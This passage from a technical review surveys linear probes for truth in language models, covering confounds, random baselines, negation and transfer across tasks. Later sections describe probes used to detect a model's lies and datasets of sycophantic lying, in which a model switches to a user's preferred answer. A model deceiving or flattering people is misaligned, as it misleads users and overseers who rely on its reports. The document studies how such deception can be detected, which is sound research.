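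Confounds don't explain every result, though. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probe accuracies across 40 datasets and finds that they correlate with how similar the datasets are in sentence length and vocabulary. Accuracy is still well above chance after a statistical model accounts for this similarity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential claims that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. He compared each probe with a "floor", the score a predictor can reach from the input text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

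### Rich features

A probe can also succeed because the activations contain so many functions of the input that some weighted sum of them matches almost any label. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed that this can happen in a network that has learned nothing.

The simulation starts from two hidden numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed random formula turns these into 256 cosine values, and a two-layer network turns the cosines into an activation. A linear probe then predicts the two hidden numbers from the activation, and its score is R², the share of their variance that it explains. The probe reached an R² of nearly 1 on a network with random weights and only about 100 units, as high as on a trained network. This agrees with an older mathematical result that enough random features can approximate any sufficiently smooth function.

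Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, which they call a linear world model. Let z(x) be the hidden variables behind the input x, and let z̃(x) be the same variables rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlation with each other. The activation h(x) must have the form

h(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x), with E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²

Here μ is the average activation, ε is a remainder uncorrelated with z̃, and ‖W‖² is the variance the hidden variables contribute. The bound σ² limits the remainder relative to that contribution. When σ² is small, this definition requires the hidden variables to account for most of the activation's variance, whereas an ordinary probe requires only that they be readable somewhere in the activation.

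To measure this, they run the probe backwards and predict the activation from the hidden variables. The result is called reverse predictivity:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖h(x) − E[h(x)]‖²

The denominator is the total variance of the activation, and the numerator is the part that the best linear prediction misses. For networks with 1,024 units, the simulation gave these values:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
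|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The ordinary probe cannot distinguish the three networks. But when Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the activations, the points from the network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lay on a flat plane, while the points from the random network lay on a curved surface that the probe had flattened.

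The real models in the study process images. On drawn scenes with known object positions, a vision model called DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. An untrained copy had 0.33 and 0.02, though a better-tuned probe raised the copy's forward score to 0.66. Training had clearly added structure related to the positions, but most of the variance was not linearly related to them. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the measure to apply unchanged to language models, but they did not test any.

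A low reverse score is not evidence against the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Suppose an activation is the sum of 1,000 independent features of equal strength, each with its own perpendicular direction. Every feature is linear, but each accounts for 0.1% of the variance, so its reverse R² is 0.001. To allow for this, Kutluozen and colleagues divide the reverse R² by a ceiling, which is the share of variance along the r directions in which the activations vary most, where r is the number of independent hidden variables. For a single feature in this example, the ceiling is also 0.001, so the ratio is 1. DINOv3 reached 0.35 of its ceiling on one drawing style, compared with 0.05 for the untrained copy.

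Untrained language models show a weaker form of the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of 300 IMDb sentences better than chance from a BERT with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The probe probably worked because words such as "awful" and "superb" start out as different vectors, and some of that difference survives the random layers.

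*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports results for three larger models, using a method that searches for features in the raw dimensions of the activations. AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained versions and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. Depending on the model, the untrained version achieved 36% to 52% of the trained version's lead over chance. By contrast, linear probes on an untrained OthelloGPT did worse than always guessing the most common state. Random features seem to help much more with properties that are nearly obvious from the words than with those that take several steps to compute.

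### Easy data

On some datasets, the probe itself needs no training. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, is a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. It turns each question into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trains a linear probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

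The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second stops the probe from giving both texts a probability of one half. The resulting probes often agree well with the true answers, which seems to show that truth is a prominent direction.

Linear probes with random weights average 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets used for CCS. This is partly because CCS does not identify which side of its boundary is "true", so the evaluation reverses all answers if fewer than half are correct, and no probe can score below 50%. CCS still does much better, with roughly 95% in such cases, but random probes are the appropriate baseline, and its lead over them is about 20 percentage points, rather than the 45 suggested by a 50% baseline.

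A simple model indicates how much truth has to stand out for random directions to do this well. Suppose that activations vary with truth along one direction, and for unrelated reasons along many others. Let r be the variance due to truth divided by the variance due to everything else. If the unrelated variation follows a normal distribution, a random direction has an average accuracy, after any reversal, of about

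1/2 + arctan(√r)/π

This is 53% with r = 0.01 and 75% with r = 1. Reaching 75% on this model would require truth to account for half of all the variance. That is conceivable for CCS, which compares texts that differ only in the answer, so most other variation cancels out, but it would be surprising in ordinary text. Truth would also have a reverse R² of 0.5 on such data, so reverse predictivity depends on the dataset too.

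If many directions score well, a good score does little to identify the right one. After finding a direction with CCS, a researcher can remove it from the activations and search again. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first removal lowers accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and the method finds 20 perpendicular directions with similar accuracy. Removing the difference-of-means direction instead lowers accuracy to about 50%.

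A prominent direction may have nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition of CCS. In one of its experiments, film reviews ended with a randomly chosen sentence saying either that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The unsupervised probes tended to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

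### Weak signals and small samples

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. A dataset can hide a concept if its labels are poorly chosen, as with OthelloGPT, or if few of its texts express the concept.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. They then used 300 sentences, of which only 30% had a marker, and gave the neutral ones random labels. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models.

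Hai and Li derived the highest AUROC that any probe can reach. Let α be the share of texts with a marker, and let s be the distance between the two groups of marked texts, measured in standard deviations. If each group follows a normal distribution and the neutral texts lie midway between the two, then

AUROC_max = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Of the pairs of texts that AUROC compares, the first term covers those in which both texts have a marker, the second those in which one does, and the third those in which neither does and the probe has to guess. When s is large, the whole expression reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2, which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. The measured values are somewhat lower because a probe trained on 300 sentences does not find the best direction. A non-linear probe cannot exceed the limit either, since under these assumptions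 the neutral texts contain nothing to find.

Sample size matters too. With 100 test texts, half from each class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.55 is compatible with chance. Even the best probe has a 50% chance of detecting a bias only if a marker appears in at least about 9.5% of 100 texts, or 5.5% of 300. When the marker is rarer than that, Hai and Li argue, a low score should be described as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

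By the same formula, if every text has a marker, any s above 4 gives an AUROC of more than 0.997, so a perfect score is little guide to how far apart the groups are. The measured values of s ranged from about 8 to 40, and the AUROC was 1.000 throughout. Truth and sentiment datasets from which researchers have removed the doubtful cases may well have the same problem. Templates also made the groups look further apart than in more natural text. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, s fell by about half or more, for example from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUROC never fell below 0.98.

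Clean data can also hide a confound. Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender correlated at 0.8 with whether the sentence described a profession or a trait, then tested the probe on balanced data. With markers in 30% of sentences, the AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. This effect is much milder than in the toy example, and the experiment was noisy. With markers in every sentence, the effect was invisible because the scores were at their ceiling.

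Neutral texts are hard to identify in practice. A gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender markers also separated unmarked sentences about stereotypically male and female professions, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. If the labels in a real corpus follow such stereotypes, counting explicit markers will underestimate the signal available to a probe.

A score can also fall on new data because the data have become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. The models received each study's result and its sampling error, and had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies in order to weight them correctly. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight. On new data with relatively more sampling error, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the representation had failed to generalise. But the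 best possible prediction from the full input, which Garg calls the ceiling, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. He therefore calculated the share of the available range that the probe recovered:

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor here, the R² that the sampling errors alone allow, was 0.01 on the original data and 0.09 on the new data. The share was 0.78 on the original data and 0.82 on the new data, so the representation had not become less informative. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly in a simulation, but researchers can only estimate it for natural text, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

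## Do truth directions learned from simple statements work on other text?

A truth probe that scores well on held-out sentences from its own dataset may have learned some other property that correlates with truth in that dataset. A stricter test is transfer, the probe's performance on a dataset it was not trained on. The 2023 and 2024 studies of transfer used models that have long since been replaced, but researchers still study the questions those studies raised.

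### New topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five of their six topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its success does not by itself show that truth has a direction. Layer 20 worked best on OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model from Meta. Accuracy at that layer averaged 71%, with 81% for both cities and companies, 73% for inventions, 68% for scientific facts, 62% for elements and 61% for animals. On LLaMA 2-7B, the average was 83%.

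The same classifier reached only 54% on activations from BERT, which suggests that the wording of the sentences reveals little about whether they are true. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when prompted with a few labelled examples to judge the statements directly. The low scores for elements and animals are harder to interpret, because the classifier may have failed to transfer or OPT-6.7b may not have learned many atomic numbers.

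Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and then negated some of the test statements, for example "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
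|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify a negated statement correctly exactly when it misclassified the original, which is about 18% of the time. The probes actually scored 37% to 41%, between that rate and chance, so "not" seems to have affected them only partly.

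Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other topic to the training data for the "more training" columns. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training sets. But the added negations were a small part of the training data. The 550 negated company statements made up about 3% of roughly 16,600 examples, so a probe could misclassify most of them and still fit the training data well.

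### Why train on statements and their opposites?

Marks and Tegmark gave negations equal weight. To decide which activations to probe, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing activations over the statement's last word and full stop shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they trained their probes on activations at those positions.

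Their explanation for failures on negation is that a model may represent two things at once: whether a statement is true, and whether the things it names belong together, as Paris and France do. A simple model makes this precise. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let a be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the activation is

h = t·u + k·a·v

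where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 and k is the strength of association relative to truth. In "The city of Paris is in France", a equals t. In "The city of Paris is not in France", a equals −t. Difference of means therefore gives

- 2(u + kv) on the plain statements
- 2(u − kv) on the negated ones
- 2u on equal numbers of both.

Training a probe on both plain and negated statements cancels the association component of its direction and leaves the truth component. A probe trained only on plain statements gives a negated statement a score of 2t(1 − k²). This score has the correct sign if k is below 1, has the wrong sign if k is above 1, and is zero if k is exactly 1. The direction learned from plain statements alone and the one learned from negated statements alone are nearly parallel for small k, perpendicular for k = 1, and nearly opposite for large k, because the cosine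 of the angle between them is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements in two datasets can be opposite, perpendicular or aligned. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated city statements are opposite in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally align in later layers. For number statements, the arrangement changes with model size. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but aligned in LLaMA-2-70B. In LLaMA-2-7B, the main visible clusters reflect surface features, such as whether the statement contains the word "eighty".

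Adding opposite statements to the training data improved probes' average accuracy on the other datasets. For probes trained on city statements, most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations, so training on "not" in one topic helped with "not" in another. For probes trained on number comparisons, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements helped even though the other test sets don't resemble number comparisons. Probes trained on both number sets were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models, regardless of the probing method. Transfer was generally worse in the 7B model.

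Probability alone does not explain this transfer. Probes trained on the "likely" set did well on plain Spanish translations, where true statements are usually the more probable ones. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially the negated ones, where true statements are usually less probable.

The causal evidence does not separate truth from probability so well. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally is in the right one. Difference of means gave these results:

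| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions learned from statements about cities clearly influence verdicts on Spanish words. With logistic regression, however, the direction from plain city statements scored only 0.13 and 0.19 for this influence in the 13B model, although its accuracy on the Spanish words was similar. The "likely" direction also had a substantial effect, which is not very surprising because all the test statements were plain translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Adding "smaller than" statements to the number probe's training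 data made it more accurate on Spanish words but much less effective at changing the 13B model's verdicts, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Training on TruthfulQA and on many datasets

In 2024 researchers extended these tests from single statements to answers and longer texts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets, which covered sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries. They compared the probes with fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model to judge answers, and with simply asking the model whether an answer is correct:

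| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Difference of means | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning the model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% |

TruthfulQA is the most likely cause of the failure. Its true and false answers apparently differ in ways that are easy to learn but do not carry over to other datasets. The probe's linear form is unlikely to be the main problem, because fine-tuning failed in almost the same way. The model also has at least some of the knowledge, since it scores 63% when asked.

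Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They held out three kinds for testing, using the same eight datasets, and trained probes on the rest. These probes reached about 70% accuracy on the unseen tasks, 14 percentage points more than a probe trained on one dataset. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and an average of ten examples from each was enough for high performance.

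They took this as support for a shared boundary between true and false. One possible confound is that GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many datasets that came with only correct ones, such as the trivia dataset TriviaQA. If its style differs from the original answers' style, a probe could learn that difference and use it across datasets. These probes also combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so they don't correspond to a single direction in the residual stream.

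The probing method seems to matter less than the training data. For Llama-2-13B-chat, eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers give about 1,400 linear probes. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of them recover more than 80% of the accuracy that the best directly trained probe reaches on each new dataset. This figure overstates how well the probes transfer, because random guessing recovers 81% of the best probe's accuracy on any dataset where that probe is only 62% accurate. The datasets also group by the paper that introduced them. Datasets from the same paper often share a prompt format, which may account for some of the transfer.

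### Which models have a consistent truth direction?

Researchers have since asked whether failures on negation come from the probe or from the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on plain statements for each of six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Both versions of Llama-2-13B and of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on five, and its instruction-tuned version on all six. In all but the weakest models, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann had found comes from the model, and that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

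The trend with capability agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found, but an AUROC just above 0.5 is a very low bar for success. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the failures. In the simple model above, truth has the direction u for every value of k, yet a probe trained only on plain statements fails on negated ones whenever k is 1 or more. Such a failure shows that association is at least as prominent as truth at that layer. A probe trained on both kinds of statement could still find u.

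Bao and colleagues checked that the structure did not come from the probes themselves. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers gave the model random weights.

They also trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on all the simple statements, plain and negated, and tested them on several kinds of text:

- **Compound statements.** The probes worked on sentences joined by "and" and by "or", but less well on "or" in three topics.
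- **Exam and trivia questions.** They transferred to question–answer pairs from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from TriviaQA. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.
- **Answers based on a supplied text.** They also transferred to reading questions and to summaries of news articles, where the text in the prompt determines what is correct.

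Adding worked examples to the prompt usually helped. On MMLU, giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the truth of the whole prompt.

In one of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered each TriviaQA question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The best probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, for an overall accuracy of about 67%, compared with 55% for accepting everything. The probe is useful as a filter, but its accuracy is far below the near-perfect scores on simple statements.

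### Unfamiliar wording

Every test described so far applies an existing probe to new text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained a new probe for each altered version of a dataset. If the new probe also does badly, the original training data cannot be the cause.

They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They altered the texts by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was to a model, they used its perplexity. For a text with tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

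PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after the preceding ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, average perplexity was lower for texts whose phrases occur more often in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

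For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both linear and non-linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true and false statements, but the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised this decline with the slope of a line fitted through the altered versions of each dataset. On the simple statements, the slope for linear probes was −0.46 for the 8B model and −0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but −0.11 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.00 for Gemma-3-4B. The decline is therefore less universal than their summary suggests.

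The larger Llama model looks less robust, which is surprising because it transfers better across negation. But the slopes are hard to compare between models. They cannot be fully standardised, because one is −5.30 and a fully standardised slope would lie between −1 and 1. If they depend on the range of perplexities, a model whose perplexity rises only slightly will have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC.

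The results by topic have a similar problem. These are for non-linear probes on MMLU, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Topic | AUROC on the original text | Slope | Average perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 | 111 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 | 238 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 | 27 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 | 22 |
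| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | −0.20 | 19.3 | 19 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 15.2 | 22 |

Haller and colleagues describe marketing and sociology as robust and history as fragile. Marketing's slope is slightly steeper than the median of −0.69, although its probe starts with the highest AUROC. Virology has the flattest slope, but its probe starts close to chance, so its AUROC can't fall much. The steepest slopes belong to topics with very long questions. One to five typing errors hardly change the average perplexity of a long passage, which may exaggerate the slope. The table gives little reason to think that more familiar topics are more robust, since the two topics with the lowest perplexity have the steepest slopes.

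Two kinds of alteration do not fit the general pattern. Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC, so a probe trained on negated statements can classify them as well as a probe trained on plain statements can classify plain ones. This is strong evidence that the information is still present after negation. Translation reduced AUROC considerably without measurably increasing perplexity, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the drops in AUROC.

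Some of the drop in performance may also come from typing errors that make the labels wrong. For example, a typing error can turn one atomic number into another, and no probe could then recover the original label from the text. This would lower the best score a probe could reach, as extra sampling error did in Garg's simulation.

### Layer, task and prompt

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the layer, the task difficulty and the model's instructions. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The easiest tasks used Marks and Tegmark's city statements, including negations and pairs joined by "and". Harder tasks required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A separate series used sums with one, two or three operations.

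A probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 8. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lies along one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.09 at layer 7, and 0.33 each at layer 12. By layer 16, the direction that does not reverse was stronger. These results fit the simple model well. In that model, the ratio of the two shares is k², so k is about 2 at layer 7, where the probe should give reversed answers, and 1 at layer 12, where it should be useless.

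Given these results, some of the failures on negation that Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 might have disappeared a few layers later. They used one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes did worse on harder tasks, whichever layer they used. A probe trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0, perhaps because the model only has to check two facts. When the training and test lists had three cities, the score dropped sharply, and with five it was about 0.75. A probe trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6 on five-city lists. Scores fell similarly on arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three. Scores dropped on harder factual tasks in all four models tested, but the largest had only about 9 billion parameters, so probes may handle harder tasks in larger models.

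The learned directions also depended on the prompt. Earlier studies mostly gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. The directions learned with and without the question had a low cosine similarity, but rewording the question changed the direction little. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when the question was present, especially for arithmetic in the layers where the truth direction for arithmetic first appears.

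The question also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on arithmetic had limited success on facts about cities without the question, but were almost perfect on the simple facts when it was included. They still failed on counting. A meaningless prefix of the same length had little effect, and a neutral instruction to read the sentence changed the directions but did not improve transfer as much. The effect of the question varied between model families. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly for probes trained on the harder factual tasks and tested on the simple ones.

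### Does the failure lie in the probe, the dataset or the model?

Truth probes transfer fairly well to new topics, to negated statements after suitable training, and to simple questions and answers. They generally transfer more easily in larger models. Where transfer fails, retraining the probe on the new text helps find the cause. If the retrained probe succeeds, the information was in the activations and the original probe had learned the wrong direction from its training data. If it fails too, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, may not have derived the answer from that wording, or may represent it in a way the probe cannot read.

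| New text | Original probe | Probe with suitable new training | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements | often reversed in small models and early layers | works | training data without enough negations |
| Other tasks, after TruthfulQA | close to chance | about 70% after training on many other tasks | TruthfulQA |
| Simple facts after a question | worse in some layers | works | training data with only bare statements |
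| Typing errors, unusual word order | not tested | worse in most models | the model, or damage to the text |
| Translations | not tested | worse | the model, or the translation |
| Counting three or more cities | poor | about 0.75 AUROC with five cities | the model, or a non-linear representation |

In the first three rows, the model has the information, and probes trained on better data recover at least part of it. For a probe, this is the same problem as a confound, and a more complex classifier is unlikely to solve it.

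The results in the other rows do not necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts. Haller and colleagues repeated their test using only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly in their original form. The AUROC was higher throughout, but it fell at least as steeply as on the full set, with slopes of −0.67 and −0.53. The model mostly knew these answers, so the decline must come largely from how it processes the altered wording. For counting, Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own answers to future work, so a probe's failure on five cities could mean either that the model cannot count them or that it does not represent the result linearly.

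## Is there one direction for truth or many?

When a truth probe fails on new text, the model may have a separate truth direction for that kind of text, or it may have a general direction that the probe missed because of its training data. Researchers have defended both explanations. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in which texts they used and how they compared directions.

### A plane for truth and negation

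In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argued for a general truth direction. They found that activations of true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other separates them with the sides swapped for negated statements. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

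In the model h = t·u + k·a·v from the previous section, u is the general direction and v is the one that reverses. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a classifier that learns u from simple statements detected lies by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in 52 realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A reader of the summary asked whether u might combine narrower features, such as one that reverses in French text. Bürger could not rule this out, but noted that u had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios.

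Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a similar structure without using labels. They wrote each city statement in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched Llama-2-7B for directions along which the versions consistently differ. Each of the top three directions matched one recognisable property: the truth of the statement, whether the city and country belong together, or the presence of "not". This match is the informative result. The method always produces perpendicular directions, and the averages of four groups can differ along at most three, so we learn nothing about the model from the angles between the directions or from their number.

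On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the strongest direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. The second-strongest predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. A model can therefore seem not to represent truth when another property varies more between a dataset's right and wrong answers.

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer, which for Llama was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the general and reversing directions are equally strong at that layer, but that the general one dominates in later layers. They therefore regard the plane as a transitional stage in the model's processing. This strengthens the case for a general direction for simple factual statements.

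### Seven tasks with little in common

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using answers that the models generated themselves. The answers came from seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA mainly test factual recall, SQuAD asks about a supplied passage, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain mathematical word problems. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. Azizian and colleagues then trained a logistic regression probe for each task, mainly on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, and for a layer at 75% depth.

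Testing every probe on every task gives a seven-by-seven matrix with 42 transfers between different tasks. Most of these caused a substantial loss of AUROC. Probes for the three recall tasks worked on one another, while those for biology and mathematics were largely isolated. Further comparisons gave these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between probes | mostly below 0.5, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions |
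| Dimensions shared by sparse probes | mostly under 15%, but over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions |
| Two-dimensional map of the activations | clusters by task, with correctness secondary |
| Training on the other six tasks | much worse than a probe trained on the target task |
| Best weighted sum of the other six probes | also worse than the target's own probe |
| Training on all seven tasks | slightly worse than the target's own probe |

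The failure after training on six tasks is the most important result, because users will usually apply a truth probe to questions unlike its training data. A more complex classifier, which routed each input to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same tasks. Azizian and colleagues also tried to set thresholds so that the probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The most cautious method accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers.

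The geometric evidence is weaker. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for cosines of up to 0.5, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The clusters are also compatible with a shared direction, because biology and mathematics answers could lie far apart while correctness shifts both the same way. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the seven separate probes works about as well as training one on all the data. They took this as a sign of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere. But seven copies of the same direction add up to that direction, so the result does not distinguish orthogonal directions from a shared one.

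### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work in one domain. They built datasets for five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying:

| Dataset | True or honest example | False or dishonest example |
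|---|---|---|
| Definitional | a triangle has three sides | a triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | a correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | an incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | the model keeps its original answer | it switches to the answer the user prefers |
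| Expectation-inverted lying | a false statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | a true statement, after the same request |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four. For sycophancy, Ying and colleagues asked the model being tested a science question from MMLU, then asked it again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred one answer. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had originally given. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, switched to the expert's answer only 8.5% of the time.

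Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own dataset and transferred well among the five kinds of truth. A definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

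The two failures probably have different causes. In the expectation-inverted dataset, every true statement is labeled "lie", so a perfect detector of literal truth should score 0 and a perfect detector of compliance with the request should score 1. Most of the original training data followed a request for a fact, so it could not separate these two properties. Reversing the output of the probe that scored 0.28 in the other direction would raise its score to 0.72, so that probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped. The joint probe cannot be tracking literal truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in one dataset and dishonest in another.

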